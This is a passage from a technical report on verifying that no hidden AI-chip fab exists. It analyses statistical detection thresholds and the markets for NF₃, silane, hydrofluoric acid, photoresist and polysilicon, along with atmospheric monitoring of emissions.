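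Testing each month separately would be much less effective. To keep the chance of any false alarm during the year at 5%, the verifier would have to set each month's false-alarm rate at about 0.4%. The twelve tests together would then have a 47% chance of catching the diversion at least once, compared with 97% for a single test on the year's total with the same 5% false-alarm rate.

Avenhaus and Jaech proved a general version of this result. For a loss of unknown pattern spread over a fixed period, the best test uses the sum over the whole period and ignores the intermediate balances. Sandia Labs explains that the result does not apply to sudden losses. In practice, verifiers never know the pattern of a diversion, but Sandia also explains that one who did could do better by giving some months more weight than others.

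A yearly test may detect a diversion a year late, and the smaller reference plant could make a million dies in that time. Sequential tests are meant to avoid this delay by updating the evidence with each new observation and raising an alarm as soon as it crosses a set level. *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (Yılmaz, Hou and Hero, 2016) proposes one for a uranium enrichment plant that supplies several customers. The algorithm learns what several kinds of observation normally look like, then compares each new set with those patterns. The paper tests it against traditional methods in simulations, so its performance on real trade data is unknown.

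Frequent data are useful only if someone acts on them. Lyman describes a leak at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant that became public in 2005. Four years earlier, the operator and European inspectors had said that near-real-time accounting was fully operational there. The leak released solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium from a pipe beside one of the tanks where staff measured incoming material, and the loss grew steadily for eight months before anyone noticed.

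Cumulative tests also have a limit that more data cannot remove. The √n rule holds only if each month's error is independent of the last. If the verifier's model always puts the plant's needs slightly too high or too low, the cumulative error grows as fast as the total diverted. In the example, adding a persistent error of 0.5 tonnes a month to the random one lowers the signal-to-noise ratio after a year from 3.5 to 2.3. Because the diversion is only three times as large as the persistent error, the ratio can never exceed 3, however long the verifier waits, and so never reaches the 3.29 needed for 95% detection.

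If the verifier estimates normal demand from past purchases, the baseline would include purchases by any hidden fab that was already buying gas when monitoring began. If the verifier updates the baseline every year, a steady diversion that began later would also become part of it. The verifier can avoid this problem by estimating demand from the number of wafers processed and the gas each one needs, but this requires much more access to the plants.

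### Combining several inputs

A hidden fab needs dozens of inputs, and its purchases of all of them rise together. A verifier could therefore combine weak signals from several markets, just as it could combine signals from several months.

Suppose that there are k inputs, each with the same signal-to-noise ratio d. The verifier divides each surplus by its own standard error, so that tonnes of acid and square metres of silicon become comparable, and adds the results. The combined signal is k × d. How much noise there is depends on the correlation ρ between the errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall in lockstep. The variance of the sum is k + k(k − 1)ρ. Dividing the signal by the square root of this variance gives:

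combined signal-to-noise ratio = d × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

With nine inputs at d = 0.5 and independent errors, the combined value is 1.5, which would raise the chance of detection from 13% for one input to 44%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the combined value is 0.67 and the chance of detection is about one in six.

| Correlation between errors | 3 inputs | 9 inputs | 30 inputs | Upper limit with any number of inputs |
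|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 1.50 | 2.74 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 1.12 | 1.39 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

When errors are correlated, extra inputs soon stop helping. The combined ratio cannot exceed d/√ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a hundred inputs would be no better than a single input with a ratio of 0.71. At zero correlation, the verifier would need 44 inputs to reach the 3.29 threshold.

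Errors in the estimates for different chip inputs are probably highly correlated. A fab that processes more wafers than expected will use more cleaning gas, silane, photoresist and acid. If the verifier has missed a new factory or underestimated a boom, nearly every estimate will be too low, and the resulting surpluses will look much like those from a hidden fab. Measurement errors and unreported stocks are more likely to differ from one input to another.

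The formula weights every input equally because it assumes that all inputs are equally informative. If one input has a much higher ratio than the rest, the verifier should give it more weight. A single input with a ratio of 3.29 is more informative than any number of generic inputs with ratios of 0.5 and strongly correlated errors.

### Comparing inputs to cancel shared noise

A close correlation between two quantities helps the verifier if the hidden fab affects only one of them. A boom would raise both, while a diversion would raise only one. The verifier can use the unaffected quantity to estimate how much of the surplus in the other comes from the boom, and subtract that amount.

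Technology companies use this method when they test a change to a website on some of their users. People differ widely in how much they use the site, which makes the effect of the change hard to see, but their behaviour before the test predicts much of that difference. *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (2026) explains the standard correction, known as CUPED. Applied to a market, it is:

adjusted figure = Y − θ × (X − expected X)

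Y is the quantity of interest, such as sales of a gas, and X is the unaffected quantity. The best value of θ is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) shows that the correction reduces the variance to 1 − ρ² times its original value, where ρ is the correlation between X and Y.

With a correlation of 0.9, the variance falls to 0.19 of its original value and the standard error to 0.44. An input with d = 0.5 therefore rises to 0.5/0.44, or about 1.15. This single comparison raises d more than adding up 30 inputs whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. But 1.15 is still well below the threshold, and reaching it would require a correlation of almost 0.99.

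A simple ratio of the two quantities works nearly as well when the correlation is high. If both normally vary by the same percentage, the ratio raises d from 0.5 to 1.12. Below a correlation of 0.5, the ratio is noisier than the original figure because dividing by the second quantity adds more noise than it removes.

The choice of comparison is critical because if the hidden fab buys both inputs in the same proportions as everyone else, subtracting one from the other removes most of the signal along with the noise. In the example, this would reduce d from 0.5 to about 0.11.

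Inspectors may be able to detect a hidden line inside a declared fab by comparing the fab's gas use with its declared production. Under the eCFR, American fabs report their yearly output as a surface area of silicon, glass or solar cells, and an inspector could divide gas use by that area. For example, a fab that declared 10,000 m² of wafers and used 100 tonnes of gas would have used 10 kg per square metre. A hidden line that used another 18 tonnes without adding to the declared area would raise the ratio to 11.8 kg per square metre. A busy year would raise both gas use and declared area, leaving the ratio roughly unchanged.

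Comparing and combining work well together. Suppose that each of the nine inputs has a correlation of 0.9 with overall chip production, and that chip production is the only thing linking their errors. Adding the nine signals without any correction would give a ratio of 0.55. If the verifier first corrects each signal for chip production, the remaining errors are independent and the combined ratio is 3.4, just above the threshold. If those remaining errors had a correlation of 0.2 with one another, the combined ratio would be 2.1, below the threshold.

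Verifiers would also have much less data than a technology company, which can compare millions of users and choose at random who sees a change. With ten yearly observations and an estimated correlation of 0.9, the true correlation might easily be 0.84 or 0.96, and the corrected ratio for one input could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.8. A real change in the industry could also alter the relationship. If display makers switched to a different cleaning gas, for example, sales of that gas would rise relative to display output without any diversion.

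### False alarms

Even a 5% false-alarm rate would produce many false alarms, because it applies to every account the verifier tests. The OECD's data cover 1,185 fabs, so one round of tests would wrongly flag about 59. If the test also caught one real hidden line, the chance that any given flagged fab contained it would be less than 2%. Monthly tests would produce more than 700 false alarms a year, and display and solar factories would add to that total.

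The verifier can reduce the number by raising the alarm level. The last column in the table below is for the 100-tonne plant with a 5% error and a 95% chance of detection.

| False-alarm rate | Innocent suspects among 1,185 fabs | Multiplier in the formula | Threshold in the 100-tonne plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 119 | 2.93 | 15 tonnes |
| 5% | 59 | 3.29 | 16 tonnes |
| 1% | 12 | 3.97 | 20 tonnes |
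| 0.1% | 1 | 4.74 | 24 tonnes |

The verifier could cut false alarms fiftyfold by raising the threshold only 44%. That looks worthwhile for plant accounts, provided the errors are close to a bell curve. Rare, large errors matter most at such low false-alarm rates, so the real number of accounts wrongly flagged would probably be higher than one.

Lyman argues that nuclear safeguards should accept more false alarms. He considers the standards that the agency's advisers set in the 1970s too lenient, and he cites strict airport screening as evidence that the public will accept some unnecessary alarms when the danger is great. The argument is weaker for chip fabs. Doubling the false-alarm rate from 5% to 10% would lower the threshold by only 11%, and inspectors would have to investigate about 60 more innocent fabs in every round. Each investigation would expose a company's production data, and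 companies might cooperate less after several mistaken ones.

A second test could clear most of the innocent suspects without raising the first test's threshold. If it used independent evidence and had the same error rates, about 3 of the 59 would fail again. Both tests would detect a diversion 90% of the time if it was large enough for each to have a 95% chance of detecting it. Electricity use or an unannounced stocktake might provide independent evidence. Repeating the original calculation a year later would not, because a fab whose recipes need more gas than average would fail every year until inspectors corrected their estimate for that fab.

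## Gases and chemicals shared with display and solar factories

Display and solar factories coat far larger areas than chip fabs do, so they are a major source of background demand for the gases that deposit thin films and clean deposition chambers. They provide much less cover for inputs that must meet a chipmaker's purity standards or work with a chipmaker's lithography tools.

### Why screens and solar cells need the same gases

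Each pixel in a modern screen has at least one transistor, which display makers build from thin films of silicon and silicon nitride. Glass cannot withstand the heat that chipmakers use for some of their films, so display makers deposit theirs with a plasma at a few hundred degrees. The plasma breaks up silane, which supplies the silicon, and ammonia, which supplies the nitrogen. Most solar manufacturers use the same two gases to coat their cells with about 80 nm of silicon nitride, which reduces reflection.

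Display makers, like chip fabs, clean their chambers with nitrogen trifluoride (NF₃), and the largest display chambers hold sheets of glass about three metres across. NF₃ suits the job because its molecules readily release fluorine atoms when electrons hit them, as *Cross Sections for Electron Collisions with NF3* (2018) explains. In remote plasma cleaning, a separate unit breaks up the gas first, so almost only fluorine and fragments of NF₃ enter the chamber. Solar factories use less NF₃ than their output suggests, because many wash the coated parts in acid instead.

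### Area and emissions

Chipmakers process roughly 8 million m² of silicon a year. Display makers process around 300 million m² of transistor-carrying glass, about 40 times as much. If solar manufacturers make 600 gigawatts of cells a year at about 230 watts per square metre, they process 2,600 million m², more than 300 times as much as chipmakers. These are round estimates, but the differences are too large for better figures to matter much. The smaller reference plant would process 2,500 m² a year and the larger one 8,500 m².

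Area alone exaggerates the cover, because a chip wafer goes through many more steps than a solar cell or a sheet of display glass. The UN climate panel's default emission factors allow a fairer comparison. Beu and colleagues give them per square metre of silicon, glass or solar cell:

| Industry | NF₃ (g/m²) | Sulphur hexafluoride (g/m²) | Carbon tetrafluoride (g/m²) | Nitrous oxide (g/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
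| Chips | 150 | 50 | 360 | 1,010 |
| Displays | 1.29 | 4.14 | 0.65 | 17.06 |
| Solar cells | no factor | no factor | 5 | no factor |
| MEMS | no factor | 1,860 | 15 | no factor |

Beu and colleagues intend these averages only for national greenhouse-gas totals and warn that the MEMS figures come from very little data. Per square metre, chip fabs emit more than 100 times as much NF₃ as display factories. Even with 40 times the area, display makers would emit about a third as much NF₃ as chipmakers.

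The ratio of a factory's gas emissions to its purchases varies with its equipment. In chip fabs, about 2% of NF₃ leaves the chamber unreacted after remote plasma cleaning, compared with 18–20% when the plasma forms inside the chamber. The corresponding figures for display factories are 3% and 30%. The panel's default assumption is that exhaust equipment then destroys 95% of what remains. A kilogram of NF₃ emitted by a chip fab could therefore mean that the fab used 5 kg, if it forms the plasma inside the chamber and has no exhaust treatment, or a tonne, if it uses remote plasma and treats its exhaust.

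Modern display factories release very little of the fluorinated gas they buy. DNV's *Independent Verification Opinion* (2026), an audit of the Taiwanese display maker AUO, found that exhaust equipment removed 98.75% of the company's fluorinated gas emissions in 2025, measured by their warming effect.

The chip factor can still be used to roughly estimate purchases, because the industry calculated it from how much gas fabs bought. Dividing 150 grams by the unreacted share gives 0.8 to 7.5 kg of NF₃ per square metre, or 60 to 530 grams per 300 mm wafer. The range used for the reference plants, 180 to 900 grams, overlaps with this and extends higher, as expected for leading-edge chips.

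A trade committee supplied the display factor. If it measures gas leaving the chamber after remote cleaning, display makers buy about 43 grams per square metre, or 13,000 tonnes a year. If it already accounts for exhaust treatment at the default rate, they would buy 20 times as much, several times world production. The lower figure must be closer, though it could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

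### How much NF₃ the world makes and uses

Public figures for NF₃ production are poor. The only world total comes from the Chinese market-research firm Guanyan (观研报告网), in an outline of its report *中国三氟化氮行业发展现状研究与投资前景预测报告（2026-2033年）* (2026). Guanyan puts world output in 2023 at 44,000 tonnes, of which China made about 24,000. It estimates that mainland China uses 35% of the world's supply, South Korea 25%, Taiwan 15% and Japan 10%.

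According to Mysteel's *China nitrogen trifluoride capacity rises 32% YoY by Nov* (2025), Chinese factories could make 47,000 tonnes of the gas a year by November 2025, as much as the whole world could in 2023. But the capacities Guanyan lists for individual Chinese producers in 2026 add up to only 33,000 to 36,000 tonnes. The gap is at least 11,000 tonnes, about 100 times the most the larger reference plant would use. Guanyan lists only the main firms, which may explain part of the gap.

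Estimates of Chinese demand also differ. If world use equalled world output in 2023, China's 35% share would be 15,400 tonnes. Guanyan's trade figures imply that China exported about 3,900 tonnes in 2024, and subtracting a similar amount from Chinese output in 2023 leaves about 20,000 tonnes. An analyst with only these sources would have an error of 10% or more before allowing for stocks or growth.

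MarketPublishers' *Global Nitrogen Trifluoride (NF3) Market Growth 2024-2030*, a vendor's market summary, attributes over half of NF₃ use to chips. Half of 44,000 tonnes, spread over 8 million m² of silicon, is about 190 grams per 300 mm wafer, close to the 180 grams that a 45 nm wafer needed. If displays take another 13,000 tonnes, up to 9,000 tonnes remain to cover solar cells, other uses and errors in the estimates. None of these figures is reliable alone, but together they suggest that chipmakers use the most NF₃, followed by display makers.

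The smaller reference plant's 6 to 32 tonnes would be 0.01–0.07% of the 2023 world total, and the larger plant's 21 to 106 tonnes would be 0.05–0.24%. The table below applies the threshold formula, with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 95% chance of detection, to four accounts a verifier might watch.

| Account | NF₃ per year | Threshold with a 5% error | Threshold with a 1% error | Error needed to detect 32 tonnes |
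|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output | 44,000 tonnes | 7,200 tonnes | 1,450 tonnes | 0.02% |
| Use in mainland China | 15,400–20,000 tonnes | 2,500–3,300 tonnes | 510–660 tonnes | 0.05–0.06% |
| Sales of the largest Chinese producer | 10,600 tonnes | 1,700 tonnes | 350 tonnes | 0.09% |
| One very large display factory | 610 tonnes | 100 tonnes | 20 tonnes | 1.6% |

The hypothetical display factory in the last row processes 120,000 sheets a month, each about 10 m², and uses 43 grams of NF₃ per square metre. The larger reference plant's maximum use would barely exceed the 5% threshold for this one factory, and the smaller plant's would be far below it. An inspector who knew the factory's recipes and output well enough to predict its needs to within 1% would probably detect a 32-tonne loss, but no one could detect it from national statistics.

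### What a supplier's records could show

The producer in the table is Peric, a state-owned company in the northern city of Handan. According to its annual report, 中船（邯郸）派瑞特种气体's *2025年年度报告* (2026), Peric produced 11,055 tonnes of NF₃ in 2025, sold 10,579 and ended the year with 368 in stock, about 136 more than it started with. It neither sold nor stored the remaining 340 tonnes. Peric says it also uses NF₃ as a raw material for other products. The amount is not suspicious, but it is more than ten times what the smaller reference plant would use, and an inspector would need the company's internal records to confirm where it went.

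Peric's customers include chipmakers such as TSMC and SMIC and display makers such as BOE and LG Display. About a third of its revenue comes from traders, who mainly resell to end users. Peric does not name its largest customer, which accounts for 13% of its sales. A treaty would have to give verifiers access to Peric's customer names and the traders' sales records, or they would lose track of much of the gas after the first sale.

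Even if every sale were recorded, a verifier would have to distinguish a hidden fab's purchases from ordinary changes in trade. Peric's NF₃ output grew by 2,000 tonnes in 2025 alone. That year, the Japanese producer Mitsui Chemicals announced that it would stop making the gas, and a few months later, in August, an explosion damaged a Japanese factory owned by another producer, Kanto Denka. Guanyan estimates that the two events removed 5,400 tonnes of supply and brought Peric new orders for 600 to 800 tonnes a year. Mysteel reports that China exported 552 tonnes in September, 56% more than a year earlier. That increase of almost 200 tonnes in one month was about six times the most that the smaller plant would use in a year.

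Growth in chip production adds to the problem. TechInsights' *Electronic Gases Market Set to Reach $6.81B in 2026* (2026) forecasts that chipmakers' spending on gases will rise by 5.5% in 2026, mainly because of advanced chips. If NF₃ use grew at the same rate from its 2023 level, it would rise by about 2,400 tonnes in a year. Beu and colleagues also report that display factories ran at between 76% and 91% of capacity in 2016. Moving from the bottom of that range to the top would raise their gas use by a fifth, or about 2,600 tonnes based on the estimate of 13,000 tonnes a year.

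### Measuring NF₃ in the air

Atmospheric measurements offer a check independent of company records. *Fully fluorinated non-carbon compounds NF3 and SF6 as ideal technosignature gases* (2023), a paper about detecting industry on other planets from these gases, puts the atmospheric lifetime of NF₃ at about 500 years. Almost all the NF₃ that factories have released is therefore still in the air. Monitoring stations measure small, brief increases above this growing background when the wind carries air from an industrial region.

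Researchers use *inverse modelling* to estimate emissions from such measurements. They start with an assumed map of emissions, use weather data to calculate what each station should have measured, and adjust the map until the calculated and actual measurements agree as closely as possible.

Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2024) applied this method to data from eight stations in a global network in *Increases in Global and East Asian Nitrogen Trifluoride (NF3) Emissions*. They estimate that world NF3 emissions rose from 1,930 ± 580 tonnes in 2015 to 3,380 ± 610 tonnes in 2021 (± one standard deviation). China's emissions rose from 930 ± 150 to 1,530 ± 200 tonnes over the same period, and South Korea's from 380 ± 70 to 650 ± 100.

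*Nitrogen Trifluoride Emissions in China from 2017 to 2021* (Weng, An and colleagues, 2024) used nine stations inside China and a different weather model to estimate 2021 emissions at 1,410 tonnes, with a range of 1,280 to 1,550. The two studies' estimates agree within their errors, which is good evidence that the method works for a large country. But the 120-tonne difference between them is more than the larger reference plant would buy in a year, and a fab releases only a small part of what it buys.

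| Yearly NF₃ emissions | Smaller plant | Larger plant |
|---|---|---|
| Remote cleaning, exhaust treated | 6–32 kg | 21–106 kg |
| Plasma inside the chamber, exhaust treated | 60–320 kg | 210–1,060 kg |
| Plasma inside the chamber, exhaust untreated | 1.3–6.4 tonnes | 4–21 tonnes |

With a standard deviation of 200 tonnes, the detection threshold for China is about 660 tonnes of emissions. The highest figure in the table is a thirtieth of that. Emissions from the smaller plant with modern equipment would be at least 20,000 times too small to detect. More stations might reduce the error several times over, but the threshold would still be far above every figure in the table.

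The map of emissions is more informative than the total, though it also has limits. Weng and colleagues found large emissions in the Pearl and Yangtze River deltas and in Hubei, where China has well-established chip industries, but also in three northern provinces, Hebei, Henan and Shandong. Peric's main NF₃ factory is in Hebei, and leaks from making the gas plausibly explain at least part of the northern emissions. A verifier might mistake an unexpected source like this for undeclared chip production.

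Leaks during production might also explain why world emissions are so high. Multiplying the climate panel's factors by the areas of silicon and display glass gives about 1,600 tonnes a year, assuming no exhaust treatment. Liu and colleagues found emissions about twice that high. They also found that Japan, the only one of the three East Asian countries that reports NF₃ emissions to the UN every year, emits more than it reports. If existing inventories are this inaccurate, a verifier cannot treat every gap between measured and declared emissions as a sign of a hidden fab.

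A station close to industry can track regional changes in more detail. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Modeling of High Global Warming Potential Perfluorinated Greenhouse Gases*, used continuous measurements from a station in Shenzhen and found that NF₃ emissions in southeastern China grew by about 40% a year between 2021 and 2023. They suggest the likely cause is growing demand from the region's chip industry. Emissions from one more fab would be very hard to notice amid growth that fast.

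Satellites can detect emissions from individual factories, but only from ones that emit far more than a fab. *Satellite observations of nitrous oxide emissions from adipic acid production* (2026) measured nitrous oxide plumes from three Chinese sites that make an ingredient of nylon. The plumes ranged from about 2 to about 56 tonnes an hour. At the climate panel's average rate for chips, the larger reference plant would release about 1 kg of nitrous oxide an hour. Even if its more complex wafers needed five times as much, the weakest plume would still be more than 400 times larger.

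### Whether purity separates the markets

A verifier could ignore most display and solar purchases if a leading-edge fab could not use what those factories buy. Suppliers describe a gas's purity by the number of nines in its percentage, so 5N means 99.999% pure and 5.5N means 99.9995%. They rate liquid chemicals mainly by metal and particle content.

Purity does little to distinguish NF₃ sold to chip makers from NF₃ sold to display makers. Chip factories use the gas to clean the chamber between wafers, so its impurities have less opportunity to reach a chip than those in a gas that becomes part of a film. Peric sells what it describes as one product, ultra-high-purity NF₃, to both chip and display makers. It supplies the gas to a 3 nm production line outside China and is testing it for 2 nm.

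Some evidence suggests a separate premium market. Guanyan reports that China's imports are mostly 5.5N or purer and now cost more on average than its exports. China imported only 79 tonnes in the first quarter of 2026, or about 320 tonnes a year at that rate. If leading-edge lines in China could use only imported gas, the detection threshold with a 5% error would fall from thousands of tonnes to about 50. That would be low enough to detect the larger plant if its use were near the top of its range. But Peric's sales to a 3 nm line suggest that leading-edge lines do not depend on imports.

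Where grades differ, a hidden fab would need either to obtain the higher grade or to purify the lower one. Peric's production process, for example, includes distillation, adsorption, chemical treatment, trace analysis and cylinder preparation. A verifier could therefore look for purification columns and instruments that measure metals in parts per billion or trillion at sites with no declared chemical business. Peric notes that Chinese makers of the most advanced film-forming chemicals import some of their high-end test equipment, so customs records might help. But universities, hospitals and ordinary chemical firms buy similar instruments, and a hidden line inside a declared chip fab would already receive chip-grade supplies.

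### Silane, ammonia and dopant gases

Solar cell production could easily hide a secret chip factory's silane use. An 80 nm film of silicon nitride contains about 0.13 grams of silicon per square metre, which takes 0.15 grams of silane with no waste. Coating 2,600 million m² of solar cells therefore takes at least 390 tonnes a year. The real figure must be several times higher, because much of the gas leaves the chamber without forming a film and some cells have more than one layer containing silicon. The smaller reference plant would use 0.6 to 3 tonnes and the larger one 2 to 10. Even if the solar industry used only the minimum, the threshold with a 5% error would be 64 tonnes.

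Solar makers buy very pure silane because impurities in the films it forms reduce a cell's efficiency. The gap between solar-grade and chip-grade purity is probably too small for a verifier to rely on. Safety rules might be more useful, since silane can catch fire on contact with air. Peric, for example, needed official approval before starting trial operation of a project to handle 500 tonnes of silane a year. A verifier could use such permits to find large stocks, although a site holding only a tonne or two would be less conspicuous.

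Ammonia is even more common, because fertiliser makers produce it in vast amounts. Chip, display and LED makers need an ultra-pure grade, and Peric's new site in Inner Mongolia can make 10,000 tonnes of it a year. If a leading-edge wafer took a kilogram, which is a guess, the larger reference plant would need 120 tonnes a year, or about 1% of the site's capacity. Solar-grade ammonia may contain too much moisture or metal for the most sensitive chip layers, but many chemical suppliers know how to remove these impurities. A verifier would learn more from where ammonia is purified than from how much of it a country buys.

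Dopant gases supply the atoms that change how silicon conducts, such as phosphorus from phosphine and boron from boron trifluoride. Purchases for a hidden fab would be hard to detect mainly because it would need so little. A heavy dose of 10¹⁵ atoms per square centimetre on a 300 mm wafer takes only the phosphorus in about 40 micrograms of phosphine. Even if 99% of the gas were wasted and each wafer received 20 such doses, the smaller plant would use about 3 kg a year. Solar and display factories also use phosphorus and boron compounds, so a few extra cylinders would not stand out among their orders. They seldom need arsine, which many chip fabs use, but makers of lasers and other gallium arsenide devices buy a lot of it. Both phosphine and arsine are extremely toxic, so safety permits and gas detectors may again be easier to find than unusual purchases.

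### Hydrofluoric acid and developer

Purity matters more for wet chemicals, because they touch the silicon directly and can leave metal behind. Suppliers commonly sort hydrofluoric acid into five grades. The lowest grade, adequate for many solar cells, allows around 100 parts per billion of each metal, while the highest, for advanced chips, allows around 0.01 parts per billion. Display makers generally buy grades in between.

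Solar makers use far more hydrofluoric acid than a hidden AI chip factory would need, but almost none of it is clean enough for a leading-edge wafer. If they used just 10 grams per square metre to clean and etch their cells, they would need 26,000 tonnes a year, compared with a minimum of 6 to 15 tonnes for the smaller reference plant. A verifier who tracked only the top grades could exclude the solar makers' acid and most of what display makers buy, leaving mainly the acid that other chip fabs use.

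The high-grade market is also easier to watch because it has fewer suppliers. *Hydrofluoric Acid Prices Climb* (Zafar, 2026) reports that demand for AI chips is raising prices and that Formosa Daikin dominates the market. Verifiers could obtain a large share of the relevant records from a few such firms. When supplies are tight, a new buyer may also find it harder to place a large order unnoticed.

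Purifying solar-grade hydrofluoric acid to the top grade would mean cutting its metal impurities ten-thousandfold. The acid attacks glass and most metals, so the distillation equipment and containers must be made from special plastics, and checking the result requires very sensitive instruments. Regular deliveries of low-grade acid to a site with such equipment but no solar production would be a useful warning sign.

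Display production could mask diverted developer more easily, because chip and display makers commonly use the same solution, often at the same strength. Developer consumption depends on the area of glass or wafer a factory processes and the number of patterns it prints on that area. Display makers print at least four or five patterns on each sheet, so they develop about 1,500 million m² a year. The smaller reference plant, with 80 patterns on each wafer, would develop 0.2 million m² a year, and the larger one 0.7 million. Display-grade developer can contain more metal and larger particles than a leading-edge fab would accept, but it is easier to filter and purify than hydrofluoric acid, so the difference in grade helps a verifier less.

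### Where display and solar demand gives no cover

Display photoresist cannot replace the resists used for the finest layers of a leading-edge chip. Display makers expose their resist with mercury lamps, mainly at 365, 405 and 436 nm, to print features of a micrometre or more. The finest chip layers need resists that respond to 193 nm or EUV light. The polymer in a typical display resist absorbs 193 nm light so strongly that only the resist near the surface would be exposed, and purifying the resist would not change this.

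Display demand cannot hide the photoresist that a hidden fab needs for its finest layers, because display factories use resists made for longer wavelengths. It can hide some of the resist for coarse layers, where leading-edge fabs also use longer-wavelength types. A verifier would need sales figures by wavelength to tell these resists apart, since trade records may combine all photoresists in one category. Even then, legacy fabs with DUV immersion tools would hide demand for 193 nm resist.

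Beu and colleagues list default factors for chip fabs' use of the etching gases hexafluorobutadiene, octafluorocyclopentene, difluoromethane and fluoromethane, but none for display or solar factories. Peric describes hexafluorobutadiene as an etching gas for advanced chip processes and has only begun supplying it in small batches. An order for one of these gases from a display or solar factory would be unusual at any size, whereas an order for 30 tonnes of NF₃ would not be.

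Tungsten hexafluoride, which is used to deposit tungsten wiring, also has little or no demand from display makers. Peric names several of them among its NF₃ customers but none among its tungsten hexafluoride customers. *日本两厂7月停产在即，芯片制造关键气体六氟化钨价格暴涨200%* (赵, 2026) reports that the world makes only 8,000 to 9,000 tonnes of the gas a year, about a fifth of its NF₃ output in 2023. With a 5% error, the threshold would still be 1,300 to 1,500 tonnes, because memory makers use the gas heavily. A wafer of 200-layer flash memory goes through about 200 tungsten deposition cycles.

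## Silicon wafers, solar cells and MEMS

A fab can reuse acid or waste less gas, but it needs at least one silicon wafer for every wafer start. Solar manufacturers process over 300 times as much silicon area as chipmakers. How well they could hide a secret fab's silicon supply depends on how close the silicon is to being a finished wafer.

### Polysilicon

Producers heat quartz with carbon to get silicon that is about 99% pure, then turn it into trichlorosilane, a liquid they can purify by distillation. In the most common method, the Siemens process, they pass the purified vapour over hot rods, where it deposits solid silicon. They break the rods into chunks of *polysilicon*, the raw material for both solar cells and chips.

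*Polysilicon Uses* (Bernreuter, 2020) reports that the chip industry took 13,600 of the 15,100 tonnes of polysilicon sold in 1995. By 2014 it took about 28,000 tonnes, and the solar industry took about 250,000. World output in 2025 was around 1.3 to 1.5 million tonnes, almost all for solar, according to a vendor's market summary, MarketPublishers' *Global Polysilicon Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032*.

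The chip industry's current share of world polysilicon output can be estimated from the wafers it buys. SEMI (2026), the industry's trade association, reports that wafer makers shipped 12,973 million square inches of silicon in 2025, or 8.4 million m². A 300 mm wafer is 0.775 mm thick and weighs about 128 grams. Crystal growing, sawing and polishing waste a lot of silicon, so making a wafer might take two to three times its weight in polysilicon. At that rate chipmakers would need 30,000 to 45,000 tonnes a year, or 2–3% of world output. The smaller reference plant would need 9 to 14 tonnes and the larger one 31 to 46.

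These amounts are too small to find in world totals. With a 5% error, the detection threshold for all polysilicon is about 230,000 tonnes. TaiyangNews' *Bernreuter Research Warns Of Polysilicon Shortage By 2028* estimates that 400,000 tonnes were in unsold stocks at the end of 2024. Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Industry Is Risking New Shortage* (2025) estimates that Chinese factories alone could then make 3.25 million tonnes a year, more than twice what the world produced in 2025.

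A verifier who estimated solar demand from outdated figures would make even larger errors. ICIS, a commodity-price service, puts polysilicon use at seven tonnes per megawatt of solar power. At that rate, 600 gigawatts of cells would take 4.2 million tonnes, about three times world output. Cells have become thinner and more efficient, and the true figure must now be well under three tonnes per megawatt.

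Purity requirements limit how much solar polysilicon could be used for chips, though less than they used to. ICIS puts solar-grade polysilicon at 6N to 8N, with 9N for some premium cells, and electronic-grade at 9N to 11N. A solar software company's guide, RatedPower's *What is polysilicon and how is it made?*, puts the grade for monocrystalline solar cells at 9N to 10N and electronic-grade at 10N to 11N, so the two grades nearly overlap.

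The difference matters because impurities can outnumber the dopant atoms that chipmakers add. A cubic centimetre of silicon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. At 6N, up to 5 × 10¹⁶ of them could be impurities, while a typical chip wafer has only about 10¹⁵ deliberately added boron atoms per cubic centimetre. At 11N, the limit is 5 × 10¹¹ impurities. Growing a crystal leaves most metals behind in the melt but removes little boron or phosphorus, so the producer has to remove those earlier.

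A producer that already makes very pure solar silicon may not need a new reactor to supply chipmakers. According to RatedPower, purity depends on how thoroughly the producer distils the trichlorosilane and whether it etches impurities off the surface of the chunks. The German company Wacker, which makes both solar and semiconductor grades, raised its capacity for semiconductor-grade polysilicon by more than 50% with a new cleaning line, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. A verifier would therefore learn more from the location of such cleaning lines than from polysilicon tonnage.

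Polysilicon for electronics also has few established suppliers to watch. German wafer maker Siltronic's *Investor Presentation* (2026) names five major producers: Wacker, Hemlock, OCI, Tokuyama and Mitsubishi. None is Chinese, although China makes 93.5% of the world's polysilicon. But most fabs buy finished wafers rather than polysilicon, so these checks would matter only if a state also made its own wafers in secret.

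### Why a solar wafer cannot become a chip wafer

Solar and chip suppliers both melt polysilicon in a crucible and pull a single crystal from the melt. The largest solar wafers are 210 mm squares, which manufacturers cut from crystals almost 300 mm across. A solar plant's crystal pullers may therefore be about the right size for chip wafers. Chip crystals need much tighter control of oxygen and microscopic voids, so their makers pull them more slowly and often place magnets around the melt. A solar plant could not simply switch to growing chip crystals, but crystal growing is the last step at which solar production gives believable cover.

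After sawing, solar and chip wafers differ in shape, thickness and surface. A solar wafer is a square about 0.15 mm thick, a fifth the thickness of a chip wafer. Solar manufacturers roughen its surface with pyramids a few micrometres high to trap light, whereas Siltronic describes flatness requirements for chip wafers on a scale of 20 nm. Polishing the solar wafer would make it even thinner, and a 210 mm square is too small to cut a 300 mm disc from. Chip tools also handle only round wafers of standard thickness.

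A hidden factory therefore could not disguise its purchases of chip wafers as part of the solar industry's 2,600 million m² of wafers a year. A verifier at a solar crystal plant could look for equipment that solar production does not need, such as double-sided polishing machines and instruments that detect particles a few tens of nanometres across.

### Which industries use each diameter

Chip wafers come in several standard diameters, and a fab's tools usually accept only one. The OECD reports that today's advanced logic and memory fabs all use 300 mm wafers. Many fabs that make display drivers, image sensors and power-management chips also use that size.

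Older fabs use 200 mm wafers, mostly for analogue chips, microcontrollers and power chips. SEMI (2022) expected capacity at this size to pass 7 million wafers a month by 2025, with power chips and MEMS causing most of the growth. Wafers of 150 mm or less go mainly into analogue chips and simple power devices, according to the electronics news site Evertiq. This part of the market is shrinking, and Siltronic stopped making these sizes in July 2025.

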